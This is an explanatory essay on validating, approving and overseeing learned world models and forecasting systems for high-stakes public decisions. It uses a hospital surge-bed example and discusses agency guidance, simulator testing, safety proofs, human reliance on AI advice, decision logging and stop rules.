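By now the authority has a backtest of its surge-bed model and perhaps a trial, a stress test and an estimate of how hospitals will react. Someone must still decide whether these results justify using the model on Mondays. The developers must state what the model is for and show how well it has performed. Experts who did not build it look for faults. The board, which answers for the consequences, then approves the model, approves it with limits or rejects it.

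How much evidence the board needs depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose a good model would save 1 million a week, while a bad one would cost an extra 3 million a week for the 20 weeks that staff would need to notice. The board could approve the model now, or it could test the model's forecasts for 20 weeks without acting on them, after which it would know whether the model was good. Compared with waiting, immediate approval gains 20 million if the model is good and loses 60 million if it is bad. If $q$ is the probability that the model is good, the board should approve it now only if $20q > 60(1-q)$, or $q > 0.75$. If staff could detect a bad model within five weeks by monitoring it more closely, the possible loss would fall to 15 million and the threshold to 0.43.

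These figures are invented, and a board can rarely determine $q$ exactly. Several American agencies have instead developed procedures for judging models.

### Banks, NASA and the drug regulator

Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (April 2026), which replaced a 2011 version, banks most closely scrutinize models that affect a lot of business or serve an important purpose, such as managing financial risk. Before using a model, a bank should normally check that its design makes sense and compare its outputs with real outcomes. If the bank urgently needs to use the model sooner, it should consider limiting the model's use and tell the people involved about its weaknesses.

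The supervisors also recommend "effective challenge" by experts who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective and have enough influence to get it changed.

Two other federal agencies issued the same guidance. None of the three will criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. The guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems able to act with some independence) because the agencies consider both new and fast-changing. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the other agencies, the three planned to request information on how banks use such systems. Until further guidance appears, a bank with a generative world model has to work out suitable controls for itself.

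NASA depends on models more than most industries do because it often builds one-of-a-kind systems that it cannot fully test in their operating environment (NASA, 2026). Its *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) includes a grid for deciding how strictly to apply the standard's 43 requirements. One axis is the consequence of a wrong decision, from negligible to catastrophic. The other is the model's influence on the decision, from negligible to controlling, where the model is the only source of information. Decisions in the red part of the grid are clear candidates for full compliance. Managers and a technical authority decide how fully to comply in the yellow part, and there is no pressing need to comply in the green part.

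On this grid, a surge-bed error that could cause deaths would count as catastrophic. If the authority had only the model to go on, its decision would be red. If it relied mainly on its own observations of demand, with limited support from the model, the decision would be yellow. It could never be green, because NASA puts even a model with negligible influence in yellow when the consequence is catastrophic.

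NASA also grades the evidence for a model. Its scale for validation could apply to the surge beds like this:

| Level | NASA's condition | A surge-bed version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Insufficient evidence | A vendor's demonstration |
| 1 | The concept addresses the problem and agrees with available reference data | Staff find the design sensible and the forecasts plausible |
| 2 | Key outputs agree with data from a sufficiently similar system | Forecasts match another authority's admissions |
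| 3 | Key outputs agree with data from the real system in a representative environment | Backtests match the authority's own admissions |
| 4 | All outputs agree with data from the real system over its full range, in its real environment | Live forecasts match admissions in quiet weeks and severe surges |

Four similar scales cover the origin of the data, the correctness of the software, technical review and the management of development. The top two levels of the technical review scale require independent reviewers. NASA advises against combining the grades, so a good validation result can't hide that the origin of the training data is unknown.

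The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) sets out a draft procedure for AI models that produce evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. A company defines the question, states the model's exact role, assesses the risk and plans its tests. It then carries out the plan, documents the results and decides whether the model is adequate for that role. The FDA encourages companies to discuss the risk and the plan with it early.

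Like NASA, the FDA assesses risk by the model's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision. In one of its examples, an AI model alone determines which trial participants can go home after taking a drug that sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction. Both factors are high, so the risk is high. In another, a model checks from images whether vials contain the right volume of a drug. A mistake would still be serious, but the manufacturer also measures a sample from each batch, so the model has less influence and the overall risk is medium.

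A second check lowers a model's influence only if it can change the decision. If the authority asks experienced staff for their own estimates but always follows the model when they disagree with it, the model's influence is still controlling.

| | Bank supervisors | NASA | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | April 2026 | Standard of March 2024, handbook of February 2026 | Draft of January 2025 |
| What determines the scrutiny | Importance to the bank, complexity, assumptions and data | Consequence and influence | Consequence and influence |
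| Who challenges the developer | Experts with independence and standing | Independent reviewers at the top two levels | The agency |
| Binding | No | Only where a NASA directive or contract requires it | No |
| Learned models | Included, except generative and agentic AI | Included when they predict how a real system behaves | Included |

The FDA's text was still a draft in February 2026 (Davies, 2026, *The FDA*). The law firm McGuireWoods reports that in January the FDA and the European Medicines Agency also released ten principles for using AI in drug development, which are not formal guidance.

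All three regimes scrutinize a model more closely when more is at stake, and they judge it for a stated use. The FDA took its main concepts from an engineering standard for medical devices, and NASA notes that this standard had adapted several ideas from NASA's own. The similarity between NASA and the FDA is therefore not independent support for their approach.

### What learned models change

The engineering standard that the FDA drew on was written for physics-based models, whose equations a reviewer can compare with known laws. A reviewer can't check a learned model's weights this way, but the Federal Reserve accepts other evidence of a sound design, such as measures that help explain the model's outputs or a comparison with other models. But a comparison is weak evidence when the models share a fault, as the weather models trained without strong hurricanes did.

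Reviewers may also be unable to trace the training data. NASA warns that even "open" AI models often come with public weights but private training data, which can make evaluation difficult or impossible. It also wants validation data to be independent of the training data. A hospital that validates a model on past admissions can't confirm this if the vendor won't disclose the training data, which may include those admissions. Testing the model on dated forecasts of future weeks avoids the problem.

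NASA's top validation level assumes that people can list a model's outputs and its range of operation. That is realistic for a model that forecasts the number of patients next week. It is much harder for a model that generates a new environment from any sentence a user types, because there is no complete list of situations to test.

When developers train a fast model to imitate a slower simulator, the fast model inherits the simulator's assumptions and adds errors of its own. EpiMind, for example, learned the effects of restrictions from a simulator, so anyone approving it would still need evidence that real epidemics follow the simulator's rules.

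### Validating the learned environment

In their July 2026 Stanford brief, Zhang and colleagues argue that these problems call for a new object of governance. Rules for generated content cover what an AI system produces, and rules for agents cover what a system may do. But a world model can also stand in for reality while people train a robot, certify a vehicle or choose an evacuation route, and any error in it then passes to every system and decision that depends on it. Zhang and colleagues therefore want governments to ask whether the learned environment itself is valid for its intended use.

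They conclude that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging a world model for safety-critical use. Older benchmarks such as VBench measure how good a video looks and how well it matches the prompt. Newer ones such as VideoPhy and PhyGenBench test physical common sense, and LIBERO tests robots on simulated tasks. But a model can score well on these and still reason poorly about physics or fail when conditions change. Co-author Fei-Fei Li adds in a Stanford HAI interview, *Why Governing World Models Is AI's Next Big Policy Challenge* (2026), that leading models now score near-perfectly on simulated tasks but their reliability in the real world remains limited.

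This conclusion is convincing for robots and generated environments, but less so for forecasts that people can compare with outcomes every week. The health authority can check whether its admissions forecasts are calibrated without a universal benchmark.

Zhang and colleagues propose four safeguards, which should become stricter as a system gets closer to safety-critical simulation or physical action:

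- **Better measurement.** The US standards agency, NIST, should develop shared tests, while agencies for each sector define the conditions to test. Until these tests mature, existing safety regimes should keep requiring rigorous field trials.
- **Independent evaluation.** Someone other than the developer should run the tests and also choose the test conditions.
- **Spatial privacy.** Once developers have validated a simulator, they should keep raw sensor data only for validation and delete what they don't need.
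- **Records of perception and action.** A system should log what it sensed, what it inferred and what it did, so that investigators can reconstruct an accident.

Li is also chief executive of World Labs, which sells world models, and her institute has received money from Nvidia and Google. The authors state that they worked independently. Some of their recommendations would suit the industry, such as public investment and holding off on rigid rules for now. Others would burden it, including independent tests and giving public buyers access to vendors' simulators. The conflict of interest is a good reason to check the brief's claims about benefits, but not a reason to dismiss its warnings about evidence.

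A related proposal, Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment*, ties the duty to validate a model to its intended use rather than its type. Under the proposal, the duty begins when a model's inferences move equipment, inform a safety decision or support a certification that others rely on. Whoever deploys the system has to establish that the learned environment is valid before trusting it. This avoids arguments about categories such as simulator and planner, which are already merging. It also means that a city that validates a traffic model for planning roadworks has to validate it again before using it to order evacuations.

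The proposal ends with questions that any approver could use. The authority might answer them like this:

| Question | The authority's answer |
|---|---|
| What must the model represent? | Demand for intensive care in the week that starts seven days after the decision |
| Which real-world evidence shows that it does? | A backtest and a winter of dated live forecasts |
| Where does it stop being reliable? | Above the highest demand at which it passed a test |
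| Has anyone tested independently whether it works in real conditions? | A university team scored it on admissions the developers had not seen |
| What happens at the edge of its competence? | Staff return to the opening rule they used before |
| Who approved the evidence, and who can stop the model? | The board approved it, and the medical director can stop it |

The authority still needs the costs and the 0.2 threshold in its decision contract to determine how accurate the model has to be, because these questions don't cover that. An approver can also use the evaluation ladder to check whether each answer supports the intended use.

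### Testing a system inside the model that trained it

A developer can train a system in a world model and then test it in the same model. Stanford HAI gives the example of a self-driving car that learns in a simulated city where wet roads are less slippery than real ones. The car learns to drive too fast in the rain and still passes its safety test, because the test contains the same mistake.

A simple calculation shows the size of the danger. If a car brakes at speed $v$ on a road with friction coefficient $\mu$, it stops after a distance of

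$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

where $g$ is 9.8 metres per second squared. Suppose the simulator sets $\mu$ at 0.7 for a wet road, but the real figure is 0.4. A car that has to be able to stop within 40 metres will learn to drive at up to 84 kilometres an hour. In the simulator it always stops in time. On the real road it needs 70 metres.

A million more simulated runs would produce the same perfect score, while an afternoon of braking tests on a wet track would reveal the error. A second simulator could reveal it only if its developers had estimated friction from different data. The Federal Reserve recommends checking a bank's models for this kind of shared weakness, because a common assumption or data source can make several of them fail at once.

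Public buyers have another problem, because the vendor may own the only detailed simulator. Zhang and colleagues describe an agency that wants to buy a self-driving shuttle and needs to know how the shuttle behaves in rare and dangerous situations. Simulation is often the only practical way to test enough of them. The vendor's simulator is usually the most useful because it includes private details of the shuttle's sensors and known faults. Without access to it or to an independently validated alternative, the agency can't tell a robust shuttle from one that does well only in situations the vendor selected.

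The authors want public buyers to be able to examine such simulators and combine them with real tests. In the Stanford HAI interview, co-author Amy Zegart says every government purchase should require this. The Federal Reserve similarly says that a bank buying a model should seek to understand how it works and compare its outputs with outcomes, even if the vendor keeps its code and data secret.

An agency could require the vendor to freeze its simulator before the agency chooses 50 ordinary situations, such as a hard stop on a wet road. The vendor would use the simulator to predict what the shuttle would do in each, and the agency would test the predictions on a track. Poor predictions would be enough to reject the simulator. Accurate predictions would justify more trust in it for similar situations, but not necessarily for a flood or a riot.

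### The Waymo World Model

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, adopted a world model based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 in February 2026. Waymo says the model is meant to simulate situations that cars almost never meet, such as a tornado, an elephant on the road or snow on the Golden Gate Bridge. Engineers can change the car's actions and the layout of the scene, and they can use written instructions to change conditions such as the weather. The model generates camera images and data for lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. It can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation.

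Waymo has a good reason to simulate events such as tornadoes, because testers cannot arrange enough real ones. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a car fails in fewer than one in 1,000 encounters with a hazard, they would need about 3,000 independent encounters without a failure, since $0.999^{3000}$ is about 0.05.

The value of a simulated tornado depends on how Waymo uses the result. If the simulated car drives into danger, engineers have found a possible fault that they can investigate by other means. An inaccurate simulation can still be useful for this, because a false alarm mainly wastes their time. A safe simulated drive is evidence of safety only if the simulated wind, debris and sensor readings are close enough to the real ones.

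Outside evidence concerns the cars more than the simulator. In 2024 researchers from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared liability claims for Waymo's cars over 25.3 million miles with those for human drivers. Waymo's cars had 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for injuries. These are strong results from real roads, though Waymo's employees took part in the study. They also predate the new world model by more than a year, so they can't show that it is accurate. Waymo has used the model while introducing its cars to new cities, but a successful launch would not show how much the model contributed.

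Waymo could seek a high validation level on NASA's scale for ordinary traffic by comparing simulated drives with its large collection of real ones. For an encounter with an elephant, it could perhaps compare the simulation with recordings of other large animals, and that comparison would reach level 2 if the animals were similar enough. A regulator should therefore grade the evidence for each kind of situation separately instead of approving the simulator as a whole.

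### Proving that an action is safe

Some researchers want to replace at least part of this testing with mathematical proof. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose combining a world model with a safety specification, which defines the acceptable outcomes, and a verifier, which checks that an AI system's actions meet the specification in the model. The verifier might prove, for instance, that the probability of harm in the model is at most $\alpha$. The AI system could propose actions by any method, however opaque, because people would rely on the proof instead of the system's reasoning.

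Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) took up the idea in Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple designed. The programme's original plan was to develop mathematical tools for writing such models and specifications, use AI to help produce the proofs, and demonstrate the approach in areas such as electricity grids. A "gatekeeper" would let another AI system act only within limits that the proofs supported.

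Suppose the health authority has 100 normal beds, 30 surge beds and 85 patients. Its model assumes that the number of patients grows by at most 20 per cent a week. There can then be at most 102 patients after one week and 122 after two, so the authority can prove that it has enough beds for two weeks if it opens the surge beds. The proof is valid, but it depends on the assumption about growth. If a new variant makes the number grow by 30 per cent a week, there will be 143 patients after two weeks and the hospitals will run out of beds.

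This is the main objection to the approach: a proof covers the model and not the world. Errors of at most $e$ per step in the model's probabilities accumulate here as in any rollout, so over $H$ steps

$$P_{\text{world}}(\text{harm}) \le P_{\text{model}}(\text{harm}) + He$$

If the proven risk in the model is 0.001 and the model's error is 0.01 per step, the limit on the real risk over ten steps is 0.101. Reducing the proven risk to one in a million would lower that limit only to about 0.100. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the world model, so more work on the proof would not remove it.

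Zou (2026) explains in *What Today's “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that world models mostly learn regularities that help with prediction and planning, while a safety case depends on operating limits, causes and assumptions that the models don't usually represent explicitly. For example, a car that is safe in good visibility has to recognise when visibility is no longer good and what this means for its driving.

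Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the guarantee depends on the world model. They reply that the model should allow for uncertainty, including possibilities to which nobody can assign a probability, and that a system can switch to a safe fallback when observations contradict the model. If the authority assumed growth of up to 30 per cent, it could prove that it has enough beds for one week, with at most 110 patients, but not for two. It could also prepare to transfer patients elsewhere if growth exceeded 30 per cent. The wider assumption makes the guarantee more believable but halves the period it covers. If the authority set no upper limit on growth, it could not prove that it has enough beds for even one week.

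The reply works best where people can justify the limits from physics or engineering and the fallback is quick. It is weaker for epidemics, markets and other systems in which people adapt, because nobody can be sure that the limits cover what people will do next. Even there, a proof can make the approver's job easier. The board can ask whether growth could exceed 30 per cent, whether all 30 surge beds will have nurses, and whether transfers could start in time, rather than whether a complex planner is safe in general.

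## Running the model and keeping responsibility clear

Once the board approves the surge-bed model, managers see its forecast every Monday before they decide. During the prospective test they made up their own minds without it. Now the quality of the decisions also depends on how much weight managers give the forecast:

$$\text{final estimate} = \text{first estimate} + w\,(\text{advice} - \text{first estimate})$$

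Suppose a manager would have put the risk of overload at 10 per cent but sees a forecast of 30 per cent. With a weight of $w = 0.3$ on the forecast, the manager's final estimate is 16 per cent and the beds stay closed, whereas with $w = 0.65$ it is 23 per cent and the beds open.

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) estimates these weights from a forecasting experiment. Participants gave a weight of 0.65 to a company's AI system and 0.55 each to a personal AI assistant and a human expert. The intervals around these estimates overlap widely, so people may trust all three about equally. On average, participants' forecasts became more accurate after they saw the advice.

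### Too much reliance and too little

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Many experiments use tasks with a right answer, because it is hard to call a single probability forecast correct or incorrect.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, had 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then offered them advice and a chance to change their answer. The comparison group was 702 people of similar age and education from an earlier survey in nine countries. In easy rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of all trials, whether the advice was right or wrong, and the comparison group did so in 9.0 per cent. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8 and 18 per cent.

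Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. That probably overstates distrust, because it counts anyone who did not switch as rejecting the advice. The 236 cadets would produce about 524 trials if each had five easy rounds and received AI advice in four rounds out of nine. The analysis has 516, close to that total, so it seems to include people whose first answer already agreed with the advice and who had no reason to switch.

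Relying too little on a system can still be deadly. In 1988, the combat system on the warship USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

A good record can make over-reliance worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more errors of this kind when automation is always highly accurate than when its accuracy varies. A surge-bed model that has done well all autumn may therefore get the least scrutiny in January. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on medical diagnosis from tissue images, time pressure increased reliance on the AI. More experienced professionals relied on it less, which protects them from bad advice but may also lead them to ignore good advice. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the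 interface and how accountable people are. The authority therefore can't use the rates for aircraft and tissue images to predict how its managers will treat a forecast.

### People and AI together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026). Both analyses use Hedges' $g$, which expresses a difference in performance in standard deviations:

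| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| AI studied | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Evidence | 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments | 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers |
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Combination against the better of people or AI alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18), from 171 effect sizes |

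On average, AI helped people, but whichever of the two was better would have done better still without the other.

One experiment in the 2024 analysis shows how this can happen. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the combination 69 per cent. When it was to classify images of birds, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the combination 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. The pooled results fit this explanation. Combinations beat people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, and fell 0.54 short of the AI alone when the AI was better.

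The authority should therefore score the model alone, staff alone, and staff who have seen the model's output. If the model alone does best, a manager's weekly review may make decisions worse unless the manager has information that the model lacks.

Neither analysis focuses on forecasts, and the 2026 one excludes simple predictive models, so it would not cover a ridge regression of admissions. AI agents carried out most of the 2026 review, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this comparison does not show that dividing the work caused the better results.

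### Adjusting forecasts in practice

Field experiments in retail are closer to the authority's problem. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports that profits at a chain of spare-parts shops were 4.92 per cent higher when merchants could change the forecasts that fed an inventory program. At another car-parts retailer, merchants' overrides cut profits by 5.77 per cent overall, though they raised profits on products whose sales were still growing. The merchants may have known things about new products that could not be learned from past sales.

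More accurate forecasts don't always lead to better results either. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes a bakery study in which AI support improved forecasts and reduced waste, but total sales fell. It also cites evidence that AI advice can make individuals more accurate while harming the group's judgement. If five managers all move towards the same forecast, averaging their estimates cancels out fewer of their errors.

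Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023), in *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, compared automation, automation that people could adjust, and AI that supported human forecasters. They argue that accuracy depends on how uncertain the forecast is and how far ahead it extends. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) lists known dangers of changing forecasts manually, including bias, overreaction and undocumented changes.

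A sensible division of work for the surge beds would have the model forecast demand and staff supply facts missing from its data. If a burst pipe closes six beds, a manager can change the number of normal beds from 100 to 94, and the program recalculates the risk. That change is easier to check than a manager's decision to raise the risk by ten points on instinct.

### A poor forecast and a better one

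The same model output can lead to opposite decisions depending on how the screen presents it:

| | Poor form | Better form |
|---|---|---|
| Headline | 94 patients expected, 100 beds available | 30% chance that patients outnumber the 100 normal beds |
| Range | None | 79 to 109 patients in 80% of simulated weeks |
| Picture | Animation of a ward with six empty beds | Chart of all 1,000 simulated weeks, with a line at 100 |
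| Options | "No action needed" | Average cost of 3 million if closed, 2 million if open |
| Main assumption | None | Surge beds avert the whole loss; if they avert only half, keeping them closed is cheaper |
| Record | "Advanced AI forecast" | 14 overloads in the last 50 weeks with a forecast near 30% |

The figure of 94 may be an excellent central estimate, but it hides a risk well above the 0.2 threshold.

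A single best scenario is even more misleading over several weeks. If each of the next six weeks has a 30 per cent chance of overload, the most likely outcome in each week is no overload. A planner who combines these weekly outcomes will forecast six weeks without overload. If the weeks are independent, the chance of that is $0.7^6$, or about 12 per cent.

With world models, realistic pictures can also make a forecast too persuasive. Tran describes a test of video models in which visual realism and physical understanding were essentially uncorrelated, so a more realistic animation of the ward is no reason to trust the forecast more. Zhang and colleagues also warn that simulations for decision-makers may make uncertain forecasts look more precise than they are.

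The better form gives managers the probability they need to apply their decision rule, but they may still misuse it. In the 2024 meta-analysis, showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference. In the 2026 meta-analysis, explanations were associated with larger improvements over people working without AI, but this result was exploratory. The authority could show each form to half its managers, using the same past weeks, and compare how often each group chooses correctly.

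### What to write down each week

Suppose a manager overrules the model. The record of that Monday might read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Data | Admissions as they stood at 8 a.m., with one hospital's figures missing |
| Model version | Forecaster 2.3, cost program 1.1 |
| Staff estimate before seeing the forecast | 20% |
| Forecast | 30%, with a range of 79 to 109 patients |
| Options shown | Open or keep closed, with average costs |
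| Recommendation | Open |
| Human choice | Keep closed, with the manager's name |
| Reason | A private hospital agreed that morning to take eight patients, which lowers the risk to 11% |
| Outcome | 91 patients, no overload |

The record lets the authority measure how much each human adjustment changed the forecast's accuracy. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for sales forecasting, recommends keeping the baseline, machine, adjusted and published forecasts. Forecast value added is the error before an adjustment minus the error after it. By the Brier score, the model's error that week was $0.3^2 = 0.09$ and the manager's was $0.11^2 = 0.012$, so the adjustment added about 0.08. One week proves little, but the average over a year would show whether overrides help. Even then, *Phorecaster365* cautions that a link between overrides and errors does not show that the reviewer caused the errors,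 since managers may intervene mostly in difficult weeks. The recorded reasons also help researchers estimate the effect of the beds, because they reveal otherwise hidden influences on the choice.

A record also makes an appeal possible. A patient whose operation the hospital postponed could ask what data the authority had, whether they were correct and who decided. Anyone reviewing the decision would need the model version to reproduce the forecast, and the list of options shown to the manager to tell whether the manager knew of an alternative.

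Responsibility for harm is harder to settle because several organisations contribute to one decision. Zhang and colleagues suggest asking whether the organisation used the model outside the setting where it was tested, whether the operator had enough information to override it, and whether the sensors suited the model. The logs they propose would also help investigators divide responsibility among developers, users, operators and the firms that assemble the system. Stanford Law School adds that the record should include the simulator version and any human intervention or action by a safety system.

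If a manager signed off on a decision after seeing only "94 patients expected" on a screen, whoever designed or approved the screen shares the responsibility, because the manager had little basis for overruling the forecast. Kahn and colleagues make a similar point about armies. If standing orders tell soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the organisation and not with an individual's bias. The record can establish what the screen showed and what the orders were, but local law determines who is liable.

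### When to stop using the model

The authority should set limits before the winter starts, when nobody is under pressure to keep a favoured system running:

| Limit | Response |
|---|---|
| Five outcomes outside the 90% range in 20 weeks | The simpler model takes over while staff investigate |
| Demand above the highest level at which the model passed a test | Staff return to the opening rule they used before |
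| No forecast by noon on Monday | Staff use the simpler model |
| Two sources of admissions data differ by more than 10% | Staff phone the hospitals before using any forecast |

The simpler model, such as a ridge regression, has to run every week and have its forecasts scored. If it sits unused for two years, staff may find in an emergency that its data feed no longer works.

One named person, here the medical director, needs the authority to stop the model without waiting for a meeting or being sure that the model is faulty. With the figures the board used for approval, a good model saves 1 million a week and a bad one costs an extra 3 million. If $b$ is the probability that the model is bad, a week's pause saves $3b$ million and loses $1-b$ million on average, so pausing is worthwhile once $b$ exceeds one quarter. The board should decide when to restart the model, because the person who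 stopped it may be reluctant to admit a false alarm, and its developers may be too eager to run it again.

Such limits matter more when testing before deployment cannot reveal every fault. Tran suggests that regulators may come to rely more on monitoring, recalls and liability after deployment, and on automatic monitors that can intervene.

Corrupted data are another reason to stop. A hospital may enter a wrong figure by accident, or someone may tamper with the training data, the sensors or the simulator. Stanford Law School therefore treats a system's learned picture of its surroundings as something to defend against attack. A forecast based on false inputs may look normal to a person checking it, and the simpler model does not protect against this if it uses the same corrupted table. The authority needs a second source of data, such as a direct count from the wards. It also needs to control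 who can change the data or the model, and to keep a trusted earlier version to restore.

### Keeping staff able to decide

Fall-back plans work only if staff can still make the decision themselves. Zhang and colleagues warn that an agency can gradually lose this ability as knowledge moves from its workers to the firms that build the models.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, show how a trial could measure the loss. They define four effects, which invented weekly costs for the surge beds can illustrate:

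| Managers | Average weekly cost in millions |
|---|---|
| Have never used the model | 3.3 |
| Use it for the first time | 3.0 |
| Have used it for two years | 3.1 |
| Lose it after two years | 3.6 |

The immediate effect is a saving of 0.3 million. The habituation effect, which comes from growing used to the model, is a loss of 0.1 million, so the global effect is a saving of 0.2 million. The skilling effect, which compares managers who have lost the model with managers who never had it, is a loss of 0.3 million here. To estimate all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi would assign some people to use the tool throughout, some never to use it, and others to start or stop at different times. Only 51 of the 274 trials of algorithmic assistance in their review dealt with changes in behaviour over time.

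In this example, if the model were unavailable one week in 50, lost skill would cost an average of only 6,000 a week, compared with a saving of about 200,000. But outages may not fall in average weeks, because the authority is most likely to withdraw the model when an epidemic has changed, which is when managers most need their own judgement. Managers can practise with little effort by writing down an estimate before they see the forecast, and occasional exercises without the model would show whether they can still do the work.

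### The cost of human review

Human review takes time, and reviewers make mistakes too. RAND's commentary *Governing at the Speed of Change* (2025) argues that state and local governments need more agility in making decisions, with AI gathering evidence and comparing options while policymakers keep the final say.

Let $e$ be the chance that a recommendation is wrong, $d$ the chance that a reviewer corrects a wrong one, and $r$ the chance that the reviewer rejects a right one. If every wrong decision costs $L$ and the delay costs $D$, review gains on average

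$$e\,d\,L - (1-e)\,r\,L - D$$

If a wrong decision loses 10 million and the model is wrong 5 per cent of the time, a reviewer who corrects 60 per cent of its mistakes but rejects 5 per cent of its good recommendations adds an average loss of 0.175 million per decision, even if the review takes no time. If a new variant makes the model wrong 20 per cent of the time, the same reviewer saves an average of 0.8 million per decision, before subtracting any losses from delay.

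Routine review of a reliable model can therefore do harm, while review in unfamiliar conditions can be very valuable. An institution has to estimate these rates from its decision records. The formula also leaves out good reasons an institution may have to keep a person in charge, such as the public's right to hold someone responsible. Delaying the surge-bed decision by an hour for review would do almost no harm, but a fire commander's road could close in that time. Hurried review is a poor compromise because time pressure also makes people more likely to accept the machine's answer. The fire service could instead agree beforehand on a few reversible actions that a system may take at once, such as sending an early warning to crews, and reserve evacuation orders for the commander.

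### Military planning

Armed forces already use AI to speed up decisions. According to Kahn and colleagues, US Central Command reportedly relied heavily on the Maven Smart System in the war with Iran, which gave commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. World models could also let planners rehearse operations that they can't safely practise, which could reveal flaws in a plan before anyone's life depends on it.

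Zhang and colleagues warn of false readiness, in which a plan or weapon looks better prepared in a simulation than it is. Suppose a plan succeeds in 95 per cent of simulated runs, but there is a 30 per cent chance that the model misrepresents how the enemy will respond. If the plan would succeed only 40 per cent of the time in that case, its overall chance of success is 78.5 per cent. An enemy who uses deception or interferes with sensors can widen the gap between simulation and reality. Tran points out that the US Defense Department's manual for testing AI-enabled systems requires tests under hostile conditions but does not address whether the simulated world used for training is trustworthy.

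The other danger is escalation. Opposing forces may hand different decisions to machines and act at very different speeds, and each keeps its arrangements secret from the other. One side could then mistake an automatic manoeuvre for a deliberate attack. The past crises used to train a model may include no such exchange, so the model's estimate of how the other side will respond deserves little confidence. Planners should test whether a plan remains acceptable if the other side misreads it, and decide beforehand which steps must wait for a human commander.
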